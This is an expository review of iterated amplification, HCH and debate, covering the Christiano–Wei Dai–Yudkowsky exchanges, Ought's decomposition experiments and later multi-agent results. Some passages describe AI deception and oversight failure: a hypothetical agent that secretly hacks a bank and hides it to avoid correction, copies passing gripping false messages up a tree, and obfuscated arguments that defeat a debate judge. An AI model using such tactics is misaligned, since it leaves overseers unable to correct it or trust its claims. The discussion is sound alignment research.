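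Wei Dai argued in 2018 that limiting an overseer to small inputs might remove the human judgement that amplification was supposed to preserve. He gave the example of a good translator, who knows far more than she can explain and can use that knowledge only when she reads whole sentences in context. Being helpful seems to work the same way. To help someone, you have to work out what they mean, imagine what they would object to, and weigh their request against their other interests and their need to stay in control. Most of this depends on judgement that people can't describe. An overseer who sees only a few words at a time can't use that judgement, so she will take requests too literally and won't realise that she has misunderstood them.

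A message might ask an assistant to move an elderly woman's savings to a new account and to finish before her daughter visits. Someone who read all of it might suspect fraud. A copy that sees only "move the savings to the new account" or only "finish before the visit" has no reason to suspect it. Another copy could ask whether the message shows signs of fraud, but only if something prompted it to.

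The group could try to learn what being helpful involves from books or from people outside the system. Wei Dai thought this would bring back the same problem, because consulting outsiders in large chunks risks corrupting them and then learning from corrupted people, while consulting them in small chunks misses what they know. He also saw no clear reason to prefer this to acquiring the same knowledge directly through ordinary machine learning.

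Christiano accepted that dividing tasks so finely would lose some abilities, but he thought corrigibility could be preserved. Wei Dai had asked about an AI system that is told to make money and secretly hacks into its user's bank, not knowing that this is against her morals. Christiano classed this as a failure of competence that a reasonably able agent would avoid. The same act would be incorrigible if the agent hid it to keep her from correcting it. He argued that an agent needs much less knowledge to avoid that kind of deliberate evasion than to understand everything a user cares about. This makes corrigibility easier to preserve as an invariant, but it also means a corrigible system could do a great deal of harm through ignorance.

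Saunders warned readers against combining the advantages of the two kinds of overseer. The high-bandwidth kind reasons like a person and uses common sense, and people could already try to build it in 2018. Christiano thought the low-bandwidth kind was most likely to remain secure as systems became more powerful. It would not learn to reason from people, because people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly in tiny steps, including about philosophy and what corrigibility means. After drawing this distinction, Saunders was more nervous about whether the approach would work.

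Christiano's evidence that tiny pieces can be enough came from a game in which two debaters disagree about what a picture shows, and a judge who can't see it decides between them. One debater says that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then that the left ear lies between two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and so on, until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could therefore recognise pictures that no copy had seen. But the debaters know what the picture shows and can lead the judge to the pixel that matters, whereas an amplified system would have to start from the pixels without knowing which of them are important.

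## Early doubts that weak copies can reason beyond any one of them

In his original 2016 post, Christiano proposed a hard test for amplification. Copies of one person must write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, though each copy lasts only a day and has never studied calculus.

### A textbook that no copy understands

Teaching the theory to one copy and letting him write the book is the obvious plan, but it may fail because there may be nothing a person could read in a day that would take him from no calculus to general relativity. The understanding would then have to lie in the group's notes and questions rather than in anyone's head, and the group would still have to write individual sentences that convey the theory correctly. Christiano thought this sounded like a hard problem.

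Weak copies seem able to handle the first steps towards general relativity. To find how fast a falling stone is moving after two seconds, one copy can work out how far it falls between 2 and 2.01 seconds and divide by the time, which gives 19.65 metres per second. Another can try 2 to 2.001 seconds and get 19.60. A third can use "the speed at that moment" in a calculation without knowing how the others found it. But general relativity builds many such concepts on one another, and somebody has to judge whether a given sentence about curved spacetime would mislead a student, which seems to require several of the concepts at once.

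Current language models already know calculus from their training, so this exact test would not apply to a group of them, but the group would have the same difficulty with any idea slightly too large for one copy.

Christiano saw a closely related problem in judging experts' arguments quickly. He suspected that judging an argument is only superficially different from solving a problem from scratch, even though it looks easier, because a group that can judge arguments will find it much easier to create them. If the copies can't tell a good explanation of relativity from a bad one, adding more copies won't help.

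Arguments about this case tend to mix three questions: whether the group could write the book at all, whether it could do so efficiently enough, and whether it could do so safely. The proofs that reliable workers can run programs together nearly settle the first question, because the workers could run a program that writes the textbook, if one exists. But nobody in 2016 had such a program, and the workers would not understand what it was doing. Most doubts about amplification are therefore about efficiency or safety, even when critics say the group could never succeed.

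### A known algorithm for Go and none for thinking

In the 2018 critique that MIRI published, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo was a poor guide to amplification, partly because its programmers had started with an algorithm they understood. They knew that the results of one tree search could improve the next. But nobody knows a comparable way to choose the questions in amplification so that the answers keep improving the longer it runs.

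This is why Yudkowsky chose a test with no known algorithm, in which workers who can learn algebra in a day must invent Hessian-free optimisation. He ruled out in advance any solution in which the workers operate a machine that runs a general AI they don't understand.

He was not sure that a system of one-day workers with an IQ of 90 would ever invent fire or the wheel. He had more faith in a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano, which he believed "could do nice things". But Christiano had told him that each simulated person could work for only a day, because nobody could collect enough training examples if each example took a month.

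Christiano replied that the question should be tested by experiment. He expected groups to manage tasks he thought were even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation. But developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so any test had to start with simpler tasks.

In Christiano's scheme, the human takes the place of the missing algorithm. She divides each question however seems sensible to her, and nobody has to write down her method. Yudkowsky's objection then becomes a question of whether she has the skill to do this, and whether she can still use it when she sees only a small piece of the task.

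Jessica Taylor, lead author on MIRI's machine learning agenda, examined the wider disagreement in 2017, listing 18 intuitions behind the two sides' research. MIRI's side believed that something that looks messy often has simple principles behind it, and that researchers who don't find them are only hiding their confusion. On this view, for example, someone who trains a neural network to predict which mathematical claims are true has not learned how to reason about claims that can't yet be proved. Christiano's side believed that good reasoning may be as messy as biology, in which case an AI system will have to learn most of it.

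Taylor found all 18 at least somewhat compelling. She gave special weight to the idea that simple rules of reasoning can carry over to problems whose answers can't be checked quickly, as when scientists make predictions about distant galaxies. She thought MIRI's style of research might find algorithms that learn such rules but are far too slow to run, and that a method like Christiano's ALBA might then distil them into practical ones. On this view, the missing algorithm was a reason to pursue both kinds of research.

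Wei Dai was more pessimistic than either side. Christiano expected people with enough time to converge on good answers, but Wei Dai argued in a reply to Taylor that human thinking tends to diverge when people can't check their ideas with experiments or proofs, as with political and religious beliefs. This objection is stronger for questions about what people should value than for the relativity textbook, where the copies can at least check the mathematics. It matters for amplification because questions about values were among those Christiano hoped to avoid answering in advance.

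### Translating a sentence in pieces

The clearest example of a skill that people can't put into questions is Wei Dai's translator, who can use much of her knowledge only when she reads whole sentences. Christiano replied that even a naive method would probably work. One group of copies would turn the original text into a representation of its meaning, and another would turn that representation into text in the other language. The representations would become richer with each round of amplification, until they also covered connotations.

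Wei Dai asked to see this done for a subtly ambiguous sentence of 20 words about a teacher's class. Christiano outlined the following procedure for finding its meaning:

1. A copy divides the sentence in two at every possible place. One division puts "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" in the first part, and leaves "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time" for the second.
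2. For each division, the copy asks other copies for the most plausible meanings of each part, and how plausible each meaning is.
3. It pairs every meaning of the first part with every meaning of the second, and asks what the two could mean together.
4. It compares the results, for instance by asking what would follow if each were true, how else a speaker could have expressed it, and how likely anyone is to want to say it.

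The copies that receive the parts can divide them in the same way. To find out what a short phrase means, they can ask whether it is an idiom, which grammatical rule could have produced it, and how sentences in a database use it.

Christiano acknowledged that the full tree is exponentially slow. A 20-word sentence can be divided in 19 places, and its parts can be divided further. If the copies try every division down to single words and never save an answer, they ask for the meaning of a phrase 3¹⁹ times, or about 1.2 billion. But the sentence contains only 210 runs of consecutive words, so copies that save their answers need to ask at most 210 such questions, plus those about combining meanings. The reduction is this large only if a phrase's meaning doesn't depend on the surrounding text. If it does, the copies have to include that text in the question and can't reuse the answer elsewhere.

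The ambiguity was harder to resolve. Taken literally, the sentence means that some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still, though others may have done so. It can also mean that the class had some undisciplined children, none of whom could sit still. A fluent reader may take this second meaning without noticing the ambiguity. Christiano's procedure finds the literal meaning, but he wasn't sure it could find the second without a very large database search, or a search through similar meanings that a speaker might have confused with the literal one.

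### Skills that are harder than the task

Wei Dai saw a further problem in Christiano's answer: to translate, the copies would have to do explicit linguistics. Machine learning systems could already learn to translate in 2018, but as far as he knew, none could learn to apply linguistics well enough to recreate that ability. Amplification might therefore require a harder skill in order to achieve an easier one, in which case it would fall behind systems that learned to translate directly.

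Christiano accepted this as a general restriction on iterated amplification. He added that without the restriction the method would be almost trivial, because the copies inside HCH could do the research needed to build an aligned AI and then leave everything to that AI.

Wei Dai's sharpest example was a system that has to predict a property of a molecule. If the human knows quantum mechanics, the copies can simulate the molecule step by step, but those steps would be much harder for a learning algorithm to learn than a direct prediction. If the human doesn't know quantum mechanics, the copies have to invent it.

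Christiano replied that they don't need to do either. Amplification should find whatever structure lets an ordinary learning system make the prediction, even if that is only a rule of thumb that works for no visible reason. He also gave an example where clever questioning doesn't help. If you can see only the inputs and outputs of a random circuit of 20 logic gates, at some point you have to guess and check to work out what is inside. But he was wary of using trial and error to select whole procedures, because that brings back the usual dangers of machine learning, and he thought developers should do it carefully and as little as possible.

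This reply makes amplification more competitive but weakens its safety argument. When a skill can't be divided into steps that people understand, the system learns it the ordinary way, and people then need a separate reason to trust what it has learned. Christiano had recognised this danger in 2017, in the discussion of Taylor's assessment. He considered a system that models how people judge translations and then searches for the translation the model rates highest. He wrote that this example might well be an insurmountable obstruction, in which case his most ambitious goal, a way to turn any AI technique into an aligned version of itself, was impossible.

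Yudkowsky could accept an aligned system about 20 times slower than its rivals, but not a million times slower. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal. These limits apply to the trained system and the effort of producing it, not to the imaginary tree of copies, which can be any size as long as nobody has to run it. Wei Dai's objection matters so much because training has to succeed at every kind of step in the tree, no matter how few of the copies anyone runs.

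Human time is also a constraint. Yudkowsky discussed a scheme that trains a million predictors of human behaviour and uses real people to expose the dishonest ones. He estimated that catching predictors that cheat very rarely could take 14 million samples, each a full day of human thought, or about 38,000 years of work in total. Christiano thought a better method might need only a small, fixed number of samples for each bad predictor, but by then he was pessimistic about the scheme for other reasons.

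### The decomposition game

Much of Christiano's confidence came from a game he played with critics. A critic names a task that seems impossible to divide, and Christiano suggests a way to divide it. The critic can then name whichever part seems hardest, and they repeat the process. He reported that it seemed "very hard to get stuck". He preferred the game to writing out a complete example because the trees of subtasks quickly become too large and varied to write down.

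If he did get stuck, both players would learn of a specific candidate for an obstruction. A successful round shows less, only that a capable person who knows the whole task can think of a plausible way to divide it. That person also remembers the earlier rounds, which a fresh copy would not. Nobody carries out the steps, so nobody sees how often the copies make mistakes or how much work the task takes. The parts may also be no easier than the original task. For example, the game allows a player to divide "write a chapter on curved spacetime" into "decide what the student needs to know" and "explain it clearly", though this makes very little progress.

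Wei Dai asked for a stricter version that followed a single path from the first question to the last, with the exact text each copy receives, the questions it asks and the answer it gives. This would show whether the copies were relying on context that only the players had. Christiano responded with his outline for the sentence about the class. He gave the questions but didn't write out the meanings in full, and a translator's unspoken knowledge would have to appear in those meanings.

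Suppose the human in the game has never heard of implicature, the linguist's term for what a speaker suggests without stating it. Christiano, as the defender, could reply that the copies will eventually learn to do science and discover the concept themselves. Wei Dai pointed out that this reply works against every example, so no task could ever count as evidence against the method. Christiano didn't use it. He said that an ordinary learning system handles such cases without doing scientific research, and that amplification should use the same mechanism. This answer leaves the claim testable, but testing it means finding out whether amplification can match ordinary training, which a game played in words can't measure.

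Yudkowsky had trouble with Christiano's challenge too. He was not sure he understood the system well enough to say where it would fail. The clearest examples of where it might fail were tasks that nobody knew how to reduce to an algorithm, which were also the hardest to test with an experiment in 2018.

### Finding the copy that made the mistake

A neural network that translates badly can learn from a correction, because training adjusts all the weights that contributed to the error. In amplification the human's behaviour is fixed, and Wei Dai saw no obvious way to tell which part of a large tree of copies needed to change. Suppose a sentence has two possible meanings and the target language forces a choice between them. Hundreds of copies estimate how likely the first meaning is, and hundreds more consider the second. If the group chooses wrongly, any of those copies might have caused the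 error. A programmer debugging ordinary translation software could check each intermediate result against her own sense of language, but copies that see only fragments can't do that.

William Saunders, who had distinguished the two kinds of overseer, proposed working backwards from the correct answer. At each level, a copy would ask what changes to its helpers' answers would have made its own answer correct, and pass those corrections down. In his example, an agent breaks a vase because one copy searched a database for information about vases and found nothing. After the accident, the group traces the error to that search and records that vases are breakable. The next time, the copy that searches the database finds the warning, and the agent takes more care.

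Wei Dai replied that the fault may lie in how a copy combined the answers rather than in the answers themselves, and that several different corrections might each produce the right result. Saunders thought the group could adjust everything a little and try again, as ordinary training does. Christiano expected instead to add the bad experience to a collection and rely on the copies to consult it in future decisions. He wanted a system that made fewer errors than an ordinary learner to begin with, not one that corrected them in the same way. His approach depends on some copy realising that an old mistake is relevant to its current question, which is easier for a copy that can see the whole question.

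### Why large organisations are a warning

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth attacked the whole family of proposals that divide problems among copies. He called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and warned that he was giving a deliberately one-sided account of his intuitions, not his considered judgement. His central claim was that real bureaucracies are incompetent even though most people in them are decent and trying to help, because it is hard to coordinate people and to find a good way to divide work between them.

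One of his examples was a business owner who needs a contract but doesn't know the law, so she has to rely on a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants. Wentworth expected that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually get a much better contract. People have had strong economic reasons to solve this problem for centuries, yet he saw no good general solution. He accepted that some work divides well, as on production lines and in competitive markets. But a plan to align AI by dividing problems has to divide almost everything, and he argued that a single part that people can't divide could ruin the whole plan.

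A commenter who had worked on hardware design said that, in his experience, ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but only if they constantly explain things to one another and come to understand much of the same material. The best solution to a problem with a laser is sometimes a different algorithm, which someone who sees only the laser can't find. Sometimes the best way to solve a problem with a chip is to realise that the customer wanted something else. He expected the project to collapse if a company replaced the ten designers with a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time.

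Rohin Shah thought copies of an AI system differ from office workers in important ways. They would have less office politics, because they are identical. Their designers could also work out an elaborate method of cooperation and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. After 100 rounds in which each copy asks two questions, the group would approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ members, which could use strategies no human organisation has tried. Wentworth accepted that cooperation could be designed in advance, but said that, if so, it should be central to the proposals and researchers should be testing it on people. He saw no reason to expect size to help, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

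Wei Dai was also sceptical of HCH, but thought Wentworth had not explained why these failures would persist among copies that shared a goal and had unlimited free labour. Economists' standard explanations of inefficiency mostly assume that people have different interests. Wentworth answered that people who agree on everything still have to find out how their actions burden one another, and that he had seen coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal.

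Another commenter supported him with the example of a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted one another, yet they spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Most of the negotiation stopped when they replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. Wei Dai replied that such work may be slow and detailed without being a serious problem for HCH, which has as many workers as it needs. His reply makes the theoretical tree look more capable, but a real system has to learn all that extra work, which takes more training.

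Wentworth also worried about safety. In a large tree, a copy might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is gripping enough, the copies above will pass it on whether or not it is true. Suppose a tree has ten levels and each copy asks ten questions, so the lowest level has a billion copies. If one in a thousand of those copies sends such a message, there are a million messages, and nine readers must pass each one on for it to reach the top. If each reader passes on an ordinary message 10% of the time, the expected number that reach the top is 0.001. But if just a thousand of the messages are gripping enough that each reader passes them on half the time, about two of those reach the top. The person at the top then sees messages that the tree has in effect selected for being hard to ignore.

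No copy in this example has to mean any harm. Yudkowsky had warned of a similar danger in 2018, that an enormous group might amount to a search for whatever wins its own members' approval. Wentworth thought access to real experiments would help, because a false message is easier to stop if somebody can test it. He also thought a society of people like himself might cope by watching for the problem, but he distrusted this intuition, since most people probably believe the same about themselves.

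### Trained specialists instead of crowd workers

Shah's point about designing the cooperation in advance resembles an argument Saunders made about HCH. People often picture HCH as a crowd of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The case for trusting this arrangement is that a typical worker, Bob, means well, reasons as people do, and writes messages that others can read and monitor.

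Saunders thought this picture left out the most important part. He would find it hard to trust such a crowd as it grew, because it might hand control to an unsafe computation, deliberately or by accident. He preferred to imagine a team of safety researchers, led by Alice, who write a manual on how to divide questions safely. They run experiments to learn how people like Bob use the manual, and then monitor his work. The system's safety comes mainly from what Alice's team worked out beforehand. Bob resembles a trained translator, who can translate any ten-word English sentence into German even though nobody could write down translations of them all.

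Wei Dai objected that this gives up one of amplification's attractions, which was that ordinary human reasoning was supposed to catch problems researchers had not foreseen. With a manual, the researchers must notice and solve every critical problem before they build the system. Saunders partly agreed, saying that Bob could still spot a typing error in a question and answer sensibly, and that the team could add many checks, but that somebody would need a way to correct every kind of faulty reasoning.

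The relativity textbook's value as evidence also depends on the manual. If Alice knows the theory and writes instructions for explaining it, the copies may produce an excellent book, but the understanding came from her. The group has reasoned beyond its members only if the manual is about dividing problems in general and its author could not have written the textbook herself.

### Christiano's later emphasis

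In 2016 Christiano treated amplification mainly as a way to define good behaviour. He later described iterated amplification as a very general framework. Dividing tasks among copies was still the main candidate for the amplification step, but he said there were many ways to carry out that step.

In his comments on a 2019 summary of the approach, Christiano still preferred to train the faster agent by maximising an overseer's approval. He also described a partial success in which the resulting systems fall short of the best available AI but still help people in important ways. By that standard, the copies don't have to match every skill that ordinary training can produce.

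In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano argued that work on iterated amplification would probably be useful even if the method failed, because its subproblems will likely resemble problems that matter later. He also said that many of his disagreements with MIRI were still messy and imprecise.

Christiano had left OpenAI by December 2021, when Filan interviewed him, and was working at the Alignment Research Center on ways to align future machine learning systems. He told Filan that if alignment failed, he pictured people gradually losing track of what their AI systems were doing. He compared this to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates and can never find out why nothing happens. Wentworth recalled asking him in the summer of 2019 what he would do if Ought's experiments on dividing problems among people failed. Christiano said he would return to more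 foundational research, and by 2022 Wentworth thought he had basically done so.

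## What experiments on decomposition have found

Ought began testing decomposition on people in 2018, when language models were too weak to do the work. That year, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei trained a model by iterated amplification on five small algorithmic problems. They wrote a program to divide up the questions instead of having a person do it.

A fair test of decomposition compares a group's work with that of one worker given the same total time. Christiano's definition of amplification doesn't require the group to do better, but if the group does no better, dividing the task hasn't improved the result.

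### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought gave volunteer programmers puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require some mathematical insight and a working program. One puzzle is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player worked for ten minutes in a shared document and a code editor, then passed both to someone who had not seen the problem. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which could be checked on the website. One of these programmers working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes to solve a puzzle.

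*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reports that 103 programmers worked in relays for a total of 48 hours and solved 4 of 40 problems. That is an average of only 72 minutes per problem, so many relays may have stopped before one person working alone would have finished. Ought (2018) had also noticed that some of the volunteers could not have solved the problems alone, which makes it hard to attribute their failures to the relay.

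The longest relay is stronger evidence. Forty-one players spent nearly seven hours on one problem and made substantial progress, but one faulty line of code remained at the end. The program was too large and complicated for a newcomer to find the fault in ten minutes. Someone working alone might have made the same mistake, but would have had much longer to look for it.

One player recalled opening some problems and finding ten pages of notes with no clear next step. Reading the notes could take the whole turn. The player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a small, self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which anyone could do without understanding the rest of the problem. Ought had left the players to decide how to divide the work, but somebody has to understand a Project Euler problem before it can be divided well.

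Goldhaber and Evans concluded that a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient than people working alone, and that practice might improve it. They did not run a careful comparison of the two.

Ought's other experiments that year used a tree of questions, as in HCH. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people worked on reading questions, mostly from the SAT, an American college entrance test. In most sessions, each participant had 90 seconds per question or subquestion. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time, and judged decomposition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

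A programming experiment from the same period went much better. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built a question-answering system that caches a person's answers. He used it to evaluate two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. The system could then use his cached answers to evaluate every other expression in the language without him. Elkins already knew a complete procedure for this task and only had to enter it one step at a time. Nobody has a comparable procedure for reading comprehension, and Yudkowsky objected to amplification in general on the same grounds.

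### Judging answers without reading the text

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking groups to produce answers and asked them to judge answers instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Any interesting task had needed an enormous tree of work, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one. If an expert or a trained model can already answer a question, there is also little point in rebuilding that ability from small pieces.

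In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other a wrong but plausible one. The judge could ask up to six questions, which both experts answered. A different judge then had to use the same method to decide which of those answers was honest. The experts could lie about anything except what the review said and where it said it.

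Ought hoped that people trying to win would develop good ways of questioning the experts, but they mostly did not, and the tactics they did develop suited only this game. The trees also grew too large again. One was still unfinished after two months, although 22 people had completed 195 pieces of work on it. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, and yield to each other on the rest. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably identify the honest answer.

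*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes the last of these trials, which had a simpler design. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then supported the claim either with quotations or with smaller claims, each backed by its own quotations. A second expert added quotations to undermine each step. At least four people who had not read the review judged each step without seeing the other steps. The group accepted a claim only if it found every step convincing.

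| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims and quotations, judged separately | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The rise from 55% to 65% does not come from decomposition, because a judge who sees the claim and all the quotations is doing the whole task. Only the last row tests whether separate judges can do more. The separate judges got 34 of 49 claims right, compared with 33 of 51 for judges who saw everything, and Ought acknowledged that its results do not show a significant difference. The separate judges also had an advantage, because some of them could read more text and the researchers collected 1,552 judgments for the last row, compared with 344 for the row above it.

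Even these figures are probably too favourable. After seeing the data, Ought chose how convincing a step had to be, and it picked a different standard for each row. Under three other standards, the accuracy for divided arguments was 67%, 59% and 55%. Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate.

Some of the errors were the kind Wei Dai had predicted a translator would make if it saw only fragments. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", but meant immature adults. A reader of the full review could tell this from scattered remarks, including one that a character had finished college, but no short quotation could correct the impression left by the misleading ones.

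In this trial, Ought's own staff, who had read everything, chose how to divide the arguments, and the judges only had to evaluate the resulting pieces. This is easier than what amplification requires. Ought ended its experiments on judging at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, a tool for forecasters.

### Flaws that neither side can find

A dishonest expert in Ought's experiments could mislead a judge with a well-chosen quotation. Barnes and Christiano found a tactic that is much harder to rebut. They were testing debate, in which two people argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. In their version, each debater lists the claims that support an answer, and the debate then moves to one of those claims. This repeats until the remaining disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle.

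Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, report that they fixed many of the ways debaters could cheat. For example, a debater might make a vague statement and later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. They countered this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater, saved at the moment of the statement, that does not know what was said afterward. But they found no fix for *obfuscated arguments*, their term for long arguments for a false conclusion in which nearly every step is true and neither debater can find the false one.

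Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number known to have smaller factors that nobody has found. The honest debater can show that factors exist by citing a mathematical test. The dishonest debater claims that there are none and offers two steps, that no prime factor is smaller than X and that none is larger than X. The honest debater knows that one of these steps must be false, but she can't always tell which, because that would let her find the factors, which nobody can do. Her opponent can also say that her proof must contain a mistake somewhere.

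Barnes and Christiano did not think that a judge would really be fooled by this, because the dishonest argument looks so unlike a proof. They gave a general recipe in logic that shows how far the tactic can go. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim F. He picks some statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and argues for two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

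If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, while the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition is never met. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false, and nobody knows which. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, all but one of them true. A judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 973 to have a 95% chance.

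To the judge, an honest argument with 1,024 steps looks almost the same as a dishonest one, because every step the judge checks is correct while the other side insists that there must be an error elsewhere. The honest arguments in the debaters' physics problems also became long. In two of the problems, less than half of the argument already had about 30 steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side.

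Amplification has the same weakness. According to a reply in the comments on the post, the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a division that includes questions the model can't answer. A tree of questions that uses such a division may lead to a wrong answer, and people can't always distinguish it from a tree that uses a good division and leads to the right answer unless they unpack the whole tree.

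Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate or amplification could confirm anything a model knows, as long as some argument for it, of any length, has steps that people can follow. They now expected to trust an argument only if it is short enough to check for a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this excludes so much because a calculation that is short for an AI system may become too long for the system to ever write out in steps a person can judge.

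The finding comes from a fairly small group of human debaters. A commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. A model might also be better than a person at constructing or noticing such arguments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a theoretical way around the problem. One debater, the prover, divides a question into parts. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true instead of having to identify the false one. If one part in ten is false and no feasible calculation reveals which, the estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true. That probability is wrong for every individual part, but the prover can't exploit the error without knowing more about the parts than the estimator does. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, only one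 part in a hundred is false, and the estimator's probabilities are off by at most 0.01.

The protocol therefore removes the impossible task of finding the flaw. It is supported by a mathematical proof, which does not show whether trained models would play the game as the proof requires. The prover also chooses how to divide the question, as before. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues this line of theory for problems that divide into *q* parts at each of *d* levels. Checking the whole tree takes q^d queries, or 100,000 for ten parts and five levels, so a useful protocol has to avoid most of them.

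### A million steps with no mistakes

Long chains of work are fragile even when nobody is trying to deceive. If each step is right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result, the chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Reducing the worker's error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step allows a chain only ten times as long, 1,000 steps instead of 100, for the same chance of finishing without an error.

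This assumes that nobody notices and corrects mistakes. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) gives error rates for two AI programming agents, Claude Code and Codex, from more than 740,000 tool calls. In Claude Code, 4.6% of these calls returned an error, and a typical session included 22 results. If every error were fatal, only about 35% of such sessions would succeed. But when a tool returns an error, the agent can see that something went wrong and try again. The errors that accumulate are the ones that look like correct results, such as the bad line of code that 41 programmers passed along.

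Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), mostly at Cognizant AI Lab, used voting to catch errors of this kind. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they asked a language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier test, leading models that had to write out the whole solution were reliable only up to five or six disks.

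The researchers gave each move to several new copies of GPT-4.1 mini, which answered independently. Each copy received the current position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy that works for any even number of disks. It replied with the next move and the resulting position. The system accepted an answer when it was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the new position to the copies working on the next move. It threw away replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because these tended to come from copies whose reasoning had gone wrong.

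If a copy is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the chance that a lead of *k* votes picks the right answer is

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With a copy that is right 99% of the time, this formula gives the following chances of finishing without a mistake:

| Lead required | Average votes per step | 100 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no check) | 1 | 37% | practically 0 |
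| 2 | 2.0 | 99% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | over 99.99% | 99% |

With four times as much work, a task that was certain to fail becomes almost certain to succeed. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate on short replies was lower than this, around 1 in 1,000, so a lead of three votes was enough. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The group's success depends on voting at each step. If each copy had attempted the whole puzzle with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of any given attempt being entirely correct would have been less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁰, and there would have been no correct solutions to vote for. One copy writing out complete solutions therefore could not have matched the group, even with vastly more computation. Meyerson and colleagues call this a "multi-agent advantage", although they did not run a single agent with the same amount of computation.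 They also did not let agents write a program, which could solve the puzzle in a few lines, because they wanted to know whether models could carry out a very long procedure themselves.

The puzzle also suits decomposition unusually well. A copy needs only a short description of the disks, and the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into single moves. None of the copies had to discover how to solve the puzzle, so the group did not understand anything its members could not. Meyerson's team distinguished executing a known strategy from insight and studied only execution. They also reported early, promising results on multiplying large numbers with a version in which some copies propose how to divide a problem and others vote on the proposals. They wrote that the central question for how widely the method applies is whether there are important problems that nobody can divide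 in this way.

The errors were not fully independent either. A few moves were much harder for the model than the others for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When the researchers accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes on a step were both wrong far more often than expected by chance. Discarding those replies removed many of these shared errors. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) interprets the result as a large example of agents checking one another's small claims, but excludes debate from its own theory because a debater's messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

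Meyerson and colleagues thought such systems might also be safer, because copies with a narrow task and a limited view are easier to audit and less able to conspire. Yudkowsky, by contrast, worried about workers who can't tell what their calculation is for. The Towers of Hanoi experiment doesn't show which view is right, because no move in the puzzle could harm anyone.

### Models that choose their own divisions

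In 2019, language models were poor at breaking questions into parts. Ought trained GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, to break down questions such as which school attended by Ernest Rutherford was founded most recently. A program then searched Google for each part and combined the results, and the system answered about 30% of the questions correctly. Another task was to break down estimates, such as finding the number of cells in a tiny frog by dividing the frog's volume by a cell's volume. The model's steps matched a person's only 15% of the time on this task.

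By late 2025, a model could decide for itself how to split a text too long for it to read. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the text outside the model, as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, and can call itself on any passage and use the reply. This resembles the use of pointers in meta-execution.

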